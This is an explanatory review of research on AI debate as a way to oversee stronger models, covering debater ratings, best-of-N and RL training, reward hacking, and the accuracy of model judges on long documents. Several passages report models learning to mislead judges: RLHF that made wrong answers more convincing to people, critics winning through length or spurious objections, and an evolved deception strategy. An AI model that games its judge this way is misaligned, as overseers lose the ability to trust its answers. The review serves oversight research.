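A program searches for the ratings that minimise the squared errors between predicted and actual results. Only differences between ratings matter, so Khan and colleagues set the rating of plain Claude 2.1 to 0. GPT-4 Turbo, submitting the best of 16 drafts, had a rating of 141. The exponent for a match between them is (0 − 141)/400, or about −0.35, and 10 to that power is about 0.44. GPT-4 Turbo should therefore win 1 ÷ (1 + 0.44), or about 69%, of their debates.

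None of this shows whether the more persuasive debater is more truthful, so the team also gave each debater separate ratings for defending correct and incorrect answers. When two copies of a model debate each other, the judge's accuracy depends on the difference between these two ratings. A 200-point advantage for the correct side, for example, means 76% accuracy. Optimisation therefore makes the judge more accurate only if it raises the rating for correct answers more than the rating for incorrect ones. Adding 50 points to both would make the model more persuasive but leave the judge's accuracy unchanged.

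### Choosing the most convincing draft

To make their experts more convincing, Khan and colleagues used *best-of-N* sampling, in which an expert writes N drafts and submits the one that leads a scoring model to give the expert's answer the highest probability. In the main experiments, the scoring model was GPT-4 Turbo, which also served as the judge and hadn't read the story in either role. It scored each draft next to a placeholder from the opponent, which said only that the opponent's answer was the best choice.

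If Venn's dishonest debater writes 16 drafts about ore, the scoring model may well select one that quotes the line about not giving up an ounce, because it has no information about the coffee. It may also select the honest debater's most useful draft, which quotes the text about the crack in the landing pad. Selection can therefore improve both sides, and the experiment measures which improves more.

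In debate, the honest side improved more. Debaters with higher ratings had a larger advantage when they defended correct answers. When two copies of the same debater argued, all three judges that Khan and colleagues tried were more accurate if the debater had a higher rating. They calculated the ratings on 291 questions and measured accuracy on 400 others, so the debaters hadn't simply found good arguments for particular stories.

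In consultancy, selection had the opposite effect, and judge accuracy fell as N increased. Consultants became more persuasive, but the gain was larger for those defending wrong answers.

Some of this fall is arithmetic, because half the consultants defend wrong answers. A judge that agrees with 90% of all consultants must accept at least 80% of the wrong answers, even if it accepts every correct one, so its accuracy can't exceed 60%. Debate has no such ceiling because the judge can't agree with both sides. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo agreed with Khan and colleagues' strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. At that rate, its accuracy was bound to be poor.

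### Why would the honest debater gain more?

Khan and colleagues attribute the fall in judge accuracy under consultancy to the models' earlier training. They say RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending wrong ones. Sampling many drafts could therefore improve the defence of wrong answers more, partly by turning up deceptive approaches that the models rarely took. In debate, they say, the models became relatively better at arguing for the truth, which fits Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

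It isn't obvious why the first explanation doesn't apply to debate too. The dishonest debaters were the same models with the same training, and their drafts varied more in persuasiveness than the honest debaters' drafts, so choosing the best one should have helped them more. Presumably the opponent helps the judge by providing something to compare a misleading argument with. But the scoring model chose each draft before seeing any reply to it, so this benefit must come later.

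The upward trend also combines the effects of optimisation with differences between models. A debater's rating depended more on which model it was than on how many drafts it wrote, so the link between rating and accuracy could partly reflect GPT-4 Turbo's greater all-round ability. When the team looked only at best-of-N versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 Turbo, accuracy still rose with persuasiveness, but two models are a small basis for a trend. Arnesen and colleagues point out that the direction of the trend is unclear among the strongest debaters.

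The models' tendency towards honesty may also have helped the judge. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only models with this tendency, and that debate might not suit deceptive ones. A model that readily defends false answers could have a smaller gap between its two ratings.

Sampling also applies only mild optimisation pressure. The best of 16 drafts ranks, on average, at about the 94th percentile of what the model would write without selection. Training can go much further, because each update builds on the changes made by earlier ones. GPT-4 Turbo stopped becoming more persuasive beyond 16 drafts. The researchers suspect that the higher temperature they used for 32 drafts made the arguments too varied.

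The results also depended on the scoring model. When the base version of GPT-4 chose the drafts instead of GPT-4 Turbo, the judge was less accurate and its accuracy was less closely linked to debater skill. So in this experiment, optimising directly against the judge made its verdicts better. The opposite happened in the maths experiment above, but that experiment had no opponent and used training instead of sampling.

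Debaters' ratings from model judges don't reliably predict how well human judges will do with them. Claude 2.1 with the best of 4 drafts was rated 79, and GPT-3.5 with the best of 16 was rated −60, so Claude should win 69% of their debates. Human judges nevertheless did almost equally well with the two models. They did clearly better with GPT-4 Turbo, which was rated only 62 points above Claude.

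### Training debaters on hidden stories

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) replaced sampling with reinforcement learning. The debaters, based on Claude 2, argued about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't see. Earlier debaters at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds, so each side now made a single statement without seeing the other's.

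The reward came from the scores the judge gave to the letters A and B. If the judge preferred A, training reinforced the argument for A and discouraged the argument for B, both in proportion to the size of the preference. Meanwhile, the judge, also based on Claude 2, was trained by supervised learning to give the correct answers to 1,586 questions after reading the arguments.

Debaters won more often as training continued, and best-of-N sampling raised their ratings further. The table compares the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions with that of a "blind" judge trained on the same questions without arguments.

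| Training step | Judge with arguments | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The blind judge didn't improve, so the other judge must have learned something about evaluating arguments. Each figure in the middle column averages over all the debaters, trained and untrained, so the 4.6-point gain comes from training the judge. Radhakrishnan found no strong link between the debaters' ratings and accuracy, and suspects that current models weren't capable enough to show one. Accuracy also fell sharply when one debater was much stronger than the other, though less so with the trained judge.

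The judge can only be trained on questions with known answers, so Radhakrishnan proposed training it on those first, then freezing it and training only the debaters on a new kind of task.

Arnesen and colleagues found that training debaters made the judge more accurate. They used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and taught it the debate format with transcripts from the studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. The model then debated copies of itself. At each turn it wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each. The version that led to higher average confidence from the judge became the preferred example for a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes a model more likely to write the preferred of two texts.

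The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which the team had fine-tuned on human verdicts. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time. The team wanted a judge that agreed with them closer to 50% of the time, so that consultancy would be a stronger baseline to compare with debate.

During training, the debater's win rate against an average version of itself rose from 31% to 67%. Its Elo rating rose from about 139 points below the average to 123 above. The Elo formula predicts that a model with a 262-point lead will win 82% of its debates, and the final model beat the starting model 82.5% of the time.

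On 433 questions from the HARD validation set, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the initial ones. The debaters' reward had depended only on the judge's confidence, not on which answer was correct. Consultants also became more persuasive. The judge accepted about 50% of their answers, up from 36%, but its accuracy with them showed no clear trend. The arithmetic limit on accuracy can't explain this result, since a judge that accepts half of all consultants' answers could in principle be right every time.

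### What did the opponent contribute?

Arnesen and colleagues added two stronger versions of consultancy to find out why debate works. Each uses two consultants, one arguing for each answer, who never see each other's arguments. The table gives average accuracy across all stages of training.

| Format | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | a case for one answer | 68% |
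| Ensembled consultancy | a case for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | both cases together | 75% |
| Debate | both cases, with replies to the opening speeches | 77% |

Debate has a nine-point advantage over single consultancy, but seven of those points appear even when neither expert responds to the other, so much of the benefit seems to come from reading a case for each answer. Some of the debaters' second speeches look like refutations. In one debate about why a family is travelling through space, one side quotes a grandfather boasting of his fortune, and the other replies that this is a personal grievance and not the reason for the trip. But the team found little evidence that such replies changed the judge's mind.

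An opponent may matter more during training. The fully trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than the initial ones. The fully trained consultants quoted 70% fewer than their initial versions, although this change was barely statistically significant, and almost all the quotations in their second speech were repeated from their first. A consultant can convince the judge with unsupported claims if the judge has nothing better to compare them with, but in a debate the judge also sees the opponent's evidence.

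The debaters' improvement also carried over to another judge. An untrained GPT-4o ranked the debaters almost exactly as the training judge did, with a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the training judge's particular preferences.

The gain in accuracy is real but modest, and it may depend on starting with a small model that quotes too little. Such a model can easily improve by quoting more, which probably helps the honest side most because the story contains more support for the correct answer. Once a model quotes well, it may have to find other ways to win. Arnesen and colleagues warn that stronger models might confuse the judge or drag out debates with arguments that are hard to untangle.

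### Training an answerer that chooses its own answer

Unlike a consultant, the model in Wen and colleagues' RLHF experiment chose its own answer. The team first fine-tuned the model, a Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, to imitate answers and arguments from Michael and colleagues' debates. RLHF then made its wrong answers more convincing to people who had three minutes with the passage.

One reward model predicted how people would judge arguments about QuALITY stories, based on verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected. The other learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. The evaluators judged answers that the model gave to 250 randomly chosen questions before and after training. They earned twice as much for a correct decision and didn't know which version had written the answer.

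The evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with the first reward model, which is worse than tossing a coin, and from 40.8% to 48.2% with the second. With the first reward model, approval rose by 6.0 points while errors rose by 15.6. If the share of correct answers had stayed the same, wrongly approved answers would have risen by about 11 points and wrongly rejected answers by about 5, both as shares of all answers.

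Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the first reward model and 76% with the second, so a few gullible evaluators can't account for the result. The average increase was statistically significant in both cases (p = 0.003).

The model learned to satisfy a reward model and never received a reward from these human evaluators, but what it learned also worked on them. Arnesen and colleagues' consultants transferred less well to a new judge, so results differ on how far this kind of persuasion generalises. A developer who trains against one judge and checks with another may catch some of the exploitation, but can't rely on doing so.

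Khan et al. and Wen et al. found that optimising a single answerer for approval lowered judges' accuracy, while Arnesen et al. found no clear effect. Wen et al. didn't train debaters, so their experiment doesn't show whether an opponent would prevent the drop in accuracy when judges can read some of the text.

### Evolving the instructions

In 2025, Reedi and colleagues optimised the debaters' instructions while leaving the models unchanged. They began with 35 strategies in seven families, including rational argument, appeals to authority and emotional appeals. Debaters used these strategies in tournaments of hidden-story debates. After each tournament, the team discarded the lower-rated half of each family, and a language model wrote variations on the rest. They repeated this for 20 generations.

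In one version, a strategy's rating depended on winning debates. In another, the team rated pairs of strategies by how often they led the judge to the correct answer. Everything else stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of rewarding persuasion instead of accuracy.

Strategies evolved to persuade matched or beat those evolved for accuracy on new questions. Their accuracy also dropped less between the old questions and the new ones, with a difference of up to about 14 percentage points. A strategy can achieve a smaller drop by doing worse on the old questions, so a smaller drop does not by itself show that a strategy is better. Some runs used as few as three questions, which makes it easy for strategies selected for accuracy to succeed through quirks of those particular stories.

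In a run with the smallest model, strategies with higher ratings also led to greater accuracy on new questions, with a correlation of 0.892. However, this run used only ten questions, and the correlation included the worst performers from a family of deliberately inept strategies. A cluster of very poor debaters can produce a high correlation even if ratings barely predict accuracy among the better ones.

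In another run, with 100 questions, the family of strategies built around deception overtook rational argument in the last two generations, so a high rating doesn't show that a strategy is honest. Judge accuracy could still rise in such a tournament, because both copies of a debater use the same strategy and one of them has the correct answer.

### Debate training in 2026

The most substantial training experiments so far use mathematics instead of stories, and their judges can see the whole problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, works like RLHF except that a model gives the ratings. *Reward hacking* means earning high rewards by exploiting the judge's errors.

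In the simplest version, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its final answer was correct. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, who argued that the solution was wrong. The judge gave eight verdicts on each exchange. If six favoured the solver, the solver received a score of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

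Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts matched the correct answers less and less often. With a critic, the judge's performance held up for much longer and the solver stayed near its best accuracy. This stability would be valuable in practice because a developer without correct answers can't see when accuracy peaks, and so can't stop training at the right moment.

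The gain in peak accuracy was smaller. The solver reached 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% when training used the correct answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap. This gap is measured from training without a critic, so the figure isn't comparable with the 60% that Khan and colleagues reported for hidden stories.

Slower learning could explain some of the stability. In the debate version, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the solver, so each step put less pressure on the solver to exploit the judge. The higher peak is harder to explain this way. The team also found that training with an even weaker judge led to faster reward hacking, but letting the solver reply to the critic compensated for this.

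The critic could exploit the judge as well. In early trials without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict the players. Limits of up to 150 words kept the game balanced, but stopped critics from giving explanations that might have helped the judge.

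Wells and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in a concurrent study, also on mathematics. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary, training made the solver more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could already solve before training, and limited how much it could reason before answering. Kenton and colleagues suggest that they limited its reasoning because the model had so little left to learn. Differences like these make it hard to say why reward hacking got worse in one study and was held back in the other. Carro and colleagues still describe preventing reward hacking as an open problem.

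In debates about stories hidden from the judge, the software check would at least expose quotations the critic invented, but the training runs on stories were too short to show how much that would help under longer training. Radhakrishnan reported results for only 50 steps, and Arnesen and colleagues ran two rounds of DPO.

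## How well do model judges do when they are given the long document?

Hiding the text from the judge makes the experiment cleaner, but a developer who wanted a model to check answers about supplier contracts would give it the contracts. Some current models accept a million tokens in one prompt. In Khan and colleagues' test, GPT-4 Turbo was much more accurate when given the whole story than after a debate about it, so when the text is short, a model judge does better with the text itself than with a debate.

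Answers about a thousand pages of contracts are harder to judge than answers about a shorter document. The source may be so long that the judge overlooks the relevant lines. The answer may itself be long, such as a forty-page report instead of a yes or no. The decisive evidence may also be missing from both the source and the answer, for example if a supplier changed its terms in an email the judge never received. Researchers have mostly tested these difficulties separately.

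### Long sources

In LongRewardBench, a benchmark Tang and colleagues published in 2025, the judge gets a long context and two responses and has to pick the better response. The items cover seven kinds of task. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) ran 18 judges on 243 of these items, with contexts of about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens.

Fourteen of the judges were *decision models*, and the others were ordinary language models. A decision model reads a text and a question with fixed options, then returns a probability for each option without writing anything, which makes it cheap to run. The company TypeSafe introduced this type in 2026 with a model called Jev. Subramanian works at Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in how people evaluate models, although none of the judges in the study is Scale's.

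The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for six of the judges.

| Judge | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 84.7 | 84.7 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 83.1 | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.5 | 88.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 79.7 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 73.2 | 66.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 58.5 | 55.6 |
| Jev 1.14 | 78.0 | 66.1 | 66.7 | 61.0 | 77.8 |
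| Kev-4B | 78.0 | 59.3 | 56.2 | 56.1 | 44.4 |
| Number of items | 59 | 59 | 48 | 41 | 9 |

GPT-5.6 averaged about 81% and showed no steady decline with length. Kev-4B, a small open decision model, fell from 78% to 44%, but the last figure is based on only nine verdicts, four of them correct, so its true accuracy at that length could be anywhere from about 14% to 79%. The drop between 4K and 8K is less likely to be luck, since 59 items were tested at each length. Those lengths are also close to that of a QuALITY story.

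Length explains only a small part of GPT-5.6's errors, because it was already wrong about one time in six at 4K. More reasoning raised its accuracy over all 243 items only slightly, from 81.3% to 82.7%. On JudgeBench, a set of short problems in mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge, more reasoning raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.1%.

A judge's score on short problems can also be a poor predictor of its score on long ones. Opus 5.5 was the most accurate judge on JudgeBench, at 94.7%, but got 71.8% on LongRewardBench, about the same as the much cheaper Jev and 11 points below GPT-5.6.

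Two of the decision models accept only about 32,000 tokens and rejected most items near or above that length. Subramanian counted each rejection as a wrong verdict, so these models scored about 46% overall, although they were right 70% to 74% of the time when they answered. A rejection is much less dangerous than a wrong verdict because the developer knows that it happened.

### Is every claim in the source?

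*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) uses shorter sources, from a few tokens to nearly 10,000, but the responses being compared differ in ways that are harder to spot. Its benchmark, ContextualJudgeBench, has 2,000 pairs of responses. The judge should first check whether a response was right to answer or should have said that the source doesn't contain the answer. If both responses were right to answer, the judge should prefer the one that is faithful to the source. If both are faithful, it should prefer the more complete one, and if both are complete, the more concise one.

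In one pair, the source is an article about the 2015 draft of American basketball players. Both responses correctly name the team with the first pick, but one adds that another team got the first pick of the 2018 draft, which the article doesn't mention. To reject that response, the judge has to notice that nothing in the article supports the added claim. A judge who sees only excerpts can't confirm this.

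In other pairs, the team made the worse response by inserting quotations from the source that added nothing to the answer. A judge that treats quotations as a sign of quality might well pick the padded version.

OpenAI's o1 was the best of 20 judges, with a *consistent accuracy* of 55.3%. SFRJudge-70B, from Salesforce, where Xu and colleagues work, scored 51.4%. Consistent accuracy normally gives a judge credit only if it picks the right response in both orders, so a judge that guessed would score about 25%. The scores are therefore better than they look next to those on LongRewardBench, but even the best judge failed on nearly half the pairs. Giving judges more computation for each verdict sometimes made them worse. All of these judges are now at least a year and a half old, and newer ones would probably do better.

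A supervisor may also want to know whether the reasoning behind an answer is sound. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LRBench and Judge-R1* that human annotators can miss subtle flaws in long chains of reasoning, and that tests of the final response alone ignore how the model reached it. Their benchmark, LRBench, contains more than 100,000 examples from medicine, law and academic reviewing. Labels mark where the reasoning violates any of six principles, including logical correctness, factual consistency and groundedness. They found that leading model judges struggled to identify subtler errors in long contexts.

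### Judges that overrule the text

To avoid repeated reading, a strong model can read the document once and write a short reference answer for cheaper judges to compare other answers against. Subramanian tried this on JudgeBench with references written by GPT-5.6, and Kev-4B's accuracy rose from 66.6% to 88.0%. However, a judge that follows the reference also copies any mistake in it.

But some judges don't follow the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), judges had to mark an answer as correct if it agreed with a supplied reference and incorrect if it didn't. The researchers then replaced the references with false ones. For example, if the reference for a question about a goalkeeper is changed from Gianluigi Buffon to Elizabeth II, the judge should accept "Elizabeth II" and reject "Gianluigi Buffon".

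The table shows accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the false reference was a random answer of the same type.

| Judge | True references | False references |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Half of the answers matched the reference, so a judge that rejected every answer would score 50%. Llama scored 36.2%, so it must also have accepted some answers that contradicted the reference, presumably because they were true and it had learned those facts in training.

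The judges understood the task, since their accuracy hardly changed when Lee and colleagues replaced a reference with something the judge itself believed. Accuracy fell further when the false reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, perhaps because the judge knew more that contradicted it.

Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models aren't more reliable in this respect and that asking a judge to reason step by step doesn't solve the problem. But their figures are more encouraging for models trained to reason. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on each of the four question sets, and the reasoning version of Qwen3 lost far less than the ordinary one. The weakness may therefore matter less for the strongest current judges, but a developer who uses a small, cheap judge should check for it.

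These references were only a few words long, and a full document might persuade a judge more easily because it explains its unusual claims. But a judge could still make the same mistake with the manager's contracts. If most suppliers give thirty days' notice of a price rise but one contract allows a rise on the day of the letter, a judge might assume the usual rule even with the clause in its prompt. A test with fiction can't detect this problem, because the judge has no prior beliefs about why Venn switched off her beacon.

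### Long answers

The experts in the debate experiments had to keep each argument to about 150 words, but language models now write research reports longer than a QuALITY story, and these need judging too. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, introduced LongJudgeBench to test how well models judge long texts. Its texts average 9,250 tokens, compared with 446 in JudgeBench, and include research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, long chains of reasoning and medical reviews. Human experts provided the correct verdicts.

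The team tested seven models, in eight versions altogether, and gave each version up to four kinds of instructions. Some judges received only the task, while others also received scoring criteria, a reference such as an expert's report, or both. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference, agreed with the experts 67.4% of the time. The average over all combinations was 56.4%.

Chen and colleagues compare this average with the 50% expected from choosing randomly between two texts. The comparison is a little harsh because, in most of the data, the judge scores or ranks several texts, and a tie counts as an error unless the experts also had a tie. The team also counted an error when a text was too long for the judge or the judge refused to assess it, for example because it discussed criminal law. Some combinations scored well below 50%, which is hard to explain by poor judgement alone.

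How much a reference helped depended on the task. When the judge only had to decide whether a long chain of reasoning had reached the right result, a reference raised average accuracy from 54.9% to 81.7%, since the judge could compare the last line with the correct answer. References helped little with realistic research reports, because the judge has to decide whether twenty pages cover the subject well and can't do that just by comparing them with another report.

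Longer texts were not always harder. The researchers divided each dataset into four groups by length and tested four strong judges without giving them references or criteria. Accuracy fell with length for scientific surveys, chains of reasoning and one of the two sets of research reports. On the other set, judges did best with the second-shortest group. For creative writing, some judges did better with longer texts.

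One of the mistakes shows how length can mislead a judge. A user asked how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The response ran to about 12,000 tokens on simulation software and related topics, but only a few sentences addressed the uncertain orientation, which was the point of the question. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Khan and colleagues' judges also preferred longer arguments, but at 150 words an opponent or a reader can easily spot padding. With a response of this length, the judge has to remember the question while reading thousands of words that seem relevant.

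### Judges that search instead of reading

A judge can keep the document in a file, look up what it needs and decide when it has read enough, rather than taking in the whole text at once. It may also find evidence that nobody supplied.

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, describe such a judge as a loop. At step t, the judge has a state sₜ, which contains the answer to be checked and everything it has found so far. It chooses a check aₜ, such as a search or a page to open, and gets back a result oₜ. It then updates its notes,

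sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

and either chooses another check or gives its verdict on the basis of the final state. Here u stands for whatever method the judge uses to add a result to its notes.

Suppose the judge has to check the claim that no supplier may raise its prices without notice.

1. It starts with the claim and the three clauses cited in its support.
2. It searches the contracts for "price increase" and finds the same three clauses, all of which require notice.
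3. It considers how else a supplier could charge more and searches for "surcharge". This leads to an appendix about fuel costs.
4. It opens the appendix, reads that the surcharge applies immediately, and rejects the claim.

A judge that stopped after the second step would have accepted the false claim with more confidence than before. A speed reader who searches Venn's story for "beacon" misses her reason in the same way. A model judge can have much more time than QuALITY's speed readers, but it still has to think of the right word to search for. In a debate, an opponent who knows the contracts could suggest "surcharge" immediately.

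Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a judge, Judge-R1, to search over several turns before giving its verdict on an LRBench example. It beat single-turn judges in all three fields and on all six principles. Judge-R1 had both extra training and the ability to search, so searching alone may account for only part of the gain.

Other results are less consistent. You et al. found uneven gains for five judges of this kind on three benchmarks, using published scores and running the missing tests themselves. The benchmarks mainly test preferences between responses, and searching presumably helps little when the two responses already contain most of what the judge needs. You et al. call for tests of how reliably judges find evidence.

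Models that answer questions about long texts provide better evidence that searching works. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of giving a long input to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model got the entire text in its prompt. In the other, the text was in a file, and the model read parts of it with simple commands, such as printing a range of lines. If the conversation grew too long, typically beyond about 12,000 tokens, the model summarised its progress and continued from the summary.

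On seven benchmarks, searching changed Opus 4.5's accuracy by −0.4 to +40.0 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by +1.0 to +30.9 points, depending on the benchmark and the length limit. The models usually found what they needed before they had to write a summary, and they read little more of a long document than of a short one.

The largest gains probably overstate the benefit for judges. Opus 4.5 accepts at most 200,000 tokens, and several of the benchmarks include longer texts, which it could not have read in one piece. Four of the seven benchmarks also involve finding particular facts or numbers hidden in other text, a task that suits searching. A judge has to find a passage that supports an answer and also check whether another passage contradicts it, without knowing in advance whether there is one.

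### Documents of hundreds of pages

*XL-DocBench* (2026), by researchers at Wuhan University and Microsoft, comes closest to the manager's problem. It has 1,519 questions about annual reports, regulations, clinical guidelines, technical manuals and similar documents. The median question concerns 211 pages, and the longest set of related documents has 2,303 pages. A question might ask whether a company meets some condition, or which items appear in one report but not in another.

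Software divided the documents into sections, and a model drafted questions from summaries of several sections at a time. The researchers discarded any question that a model could answer without the document, or with one of those sections missing. Then 194 human experts checked the answers against the full documents and marked the supporting pages.

On average, an answer depends on 2.3 pages out of 297, or less than 1% of the material. But 73% of the questions need more than one page, and in 5% of them the first and last relevant pages are more than 250 pages apart. More than a third involve tables, charts or figures, which a keyword search can easily miss. For 218 questions, the correct response is that the documents don't provide an answer.

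The researchers tested models that received the documents directly and systems that searched them, and both made many errors. The average document has about 227,000 tokens, so it would fit into the prompt of a model that accepts a million. The longest set would not fit, because at the same number of tokens per page it would have about 1.8 million.

Models wouldn't necessarily fail as often on the questions people normally ask, because these questions were selected to be hard. After experts had checked 2,104 questions, the researchers removed the easier ones, leaving 1,519. The systems also had to produce an answer, whereas a judge only has to assess one and can start with any pages the answer cites. But if no page supports the answer, or the answer leaves out an item from page 250, the judge has to search the document much as the system that wrote the answer did.

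### Is a 5,000-token story still long?

A QuALITY story is a short text for a model judge in 2026. Belcak and colleagues call contexts of roughly 16,000 to 50,000 tokens "short", and those would hold between three and ten of these stories. GPT-5.6 did about as well with 8,000 tokens as with 4,000. It would have little need of debaters or a search tool if it were given the story, so the hidden-passage tests are difficult only because the judge can't see the text.

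To make length itself the obstacle, an experimenter needs much longer documents, and the correct answers then take much longer to establish. QuALITY's careful readers needed up to an hour for a story and its questions. At that pace, an average document from *XL-DocBench* would take about 40 hours. *XL-DocBench* saved time by having a model propose the questions, but a model that works from section summaries is unlikely to ask about a detail too small to appear in any of them.

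Longer documents would also change how much debate appears to help. With the stories hidden, debate raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy from 48% to 76%, closing about three-fifths of the gap to the 92.5% it scored with the full text. If a document were so long that the same judge scored only 70% with the full text, and the other two figures stayed the same, debate would recover (76 − 48) ÷ (70 − 48), or 127%, of the gap. The judge would then be more accurate listening to the debaters than reading the document itself. The 76% might not hold, though, because the debaters would have to find their evidence in the same long document.

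## Is missing information a fair substitute for missing ability?

A judge who has never read Venn's story can still understand the line about the coffee, because that takes only ordinary English. A flawed proof can be harder to judge. One well-known false proof starts from two equal numbers, a and b, and appears to show that 1 = 2. The faulty step divides both sides of an equation by a − b. An opponent can point to that step, but the judge also has to know that a − b is zero and that division by zero is undefined. A judge who doesn't know this can read the decisive line and still not know who is right.

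The main objection to tests with hidden stories is that the judge lacks information, which the experts can supply by showing the judge the right lines. People who supervise very capable AI systems may instead lack ability, and seeing more lines won't necessarily make up for that. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) call the limit on the judge in the story experiments artificial. They expect future systems to surpass people in mathematics, logic, creativity and factual knowledge too, and want experiments to include such differences.

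One reply is that many supervisors lack information rather than ability. The manager could understand any clause in her contracts. Similarly, a lawyer with a hundred thousand of the other side's emails, a doctor with thirty years of a patient's records, or an engineer with a log of everything a coding agent did overnight could often follow the important page if somebody found it. Hiding the story from the judge models these cases reasonably well, although most of these people could also open the file and read around a quotation. It is a poor model for checking a new proof in advanced mathematics. Many cases are mixed. The engineer, for example, might see the important line in the log and not realise why it is dangerous.

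Another reply comes from the theory of debate. In Irving and colleagues' proposal, the experts narrow their dispute until the judge has to check only one small step. If that works, the judge needs to be able to follow only that step, not the whole proof. Several experiments that hide no text from the judge test whether judges can do this.

### The same debates with nothing hidden

Khan and colleagues tried debate in two such settings. When GPT-4 was both debater and judge, debate was less accurate than the best ordinary prompting method on nine of ten question sets. They also created an ability gap by having GPT-4 models debate before a weaker judge, Claude 2. The arguments didn't improve Claude's answers on tasks such as MMLU, a large set of school and college exam questions. The team suspected that Claude couldn't reason well enough about the arguments to benefit from them. On GPQA, a set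 of very hard science questions, the debaters seemed to know too little to make a persuasive case.

These failures were among the reasons Khan and colleagues recommended hidden stories for testing debate. They therefore measured 76% accuracy for model judges and 88% for people in a setting they chose partly because debate works there.

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a much broader comparison in 2024, two years before the debate-training experiment described earlier. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks.

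| Type of task | What only the experts see | Sources of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | an article or explanation | QuALITY; BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles); GPQA with an expert's explanation |
| Closed | nothing | MMLU; GSM8K (school mathematics); PrOntoQA (logic); TruthfulQA (common misconceptions); GPQA without the explanation |
| Multimodal | nothing | MMMU (college questions with images) |

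The experts were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones (Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Gemma 7B). Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge the questions with images. Each judge also answered the questions without experts, and on the extractive tasks it did so again with access to the article.

On the extractive tasks, every judge did best with the article, even Gemma. Debate was next best for the other three judges. The table compares debate with having the judge answer alone, without the article.

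| Judge | Text hidden from the judge | Closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | better | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | better | worse |

On the questions with images, debate made no significant difference either (p = 0.11). Kenton and colleagues think the results from the two middle judges are the most informative about scalable oversight, because Gemma was probably too weak to use the debates and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging debaters as capable as itself. For the two middle judges, the benefit on closed tasks was small or absent.

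Debate beat consultancy on all three types of task, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because debate can beat consultancy without improving on the judge's own answers. A judge that can see the whole problem may do well by ignoring the experts, and a consultant who defends a wrong answer half the time can persuade the judge to abandon a correct one.

The judges' mistakes support the objection more directly. Kenton and colleagues read 12 PrOntoQA debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. These questions state a few rules and facts about invented or ordinary things, such as "Fae is a cat", and ask what follows from them. Each step of the reasoning is short and simple. In 11 of the 12 debates, the judge made a logical error of its own. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in the opponent's reasoning, but the judge didn't act on it.

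Errors in hidden-story debates had very different causes. When Khan and colleagues' human judges chose the wrong answer, it was usually because the honest debater had picked poor quotations. Invalid logic contributed to only 2% of the errors. Some of this contrast may come from comparing people with a model, but we would also expect it if story debates mainly test whether the judge receives the evidence and logic debates mainly test how the judge uses it.

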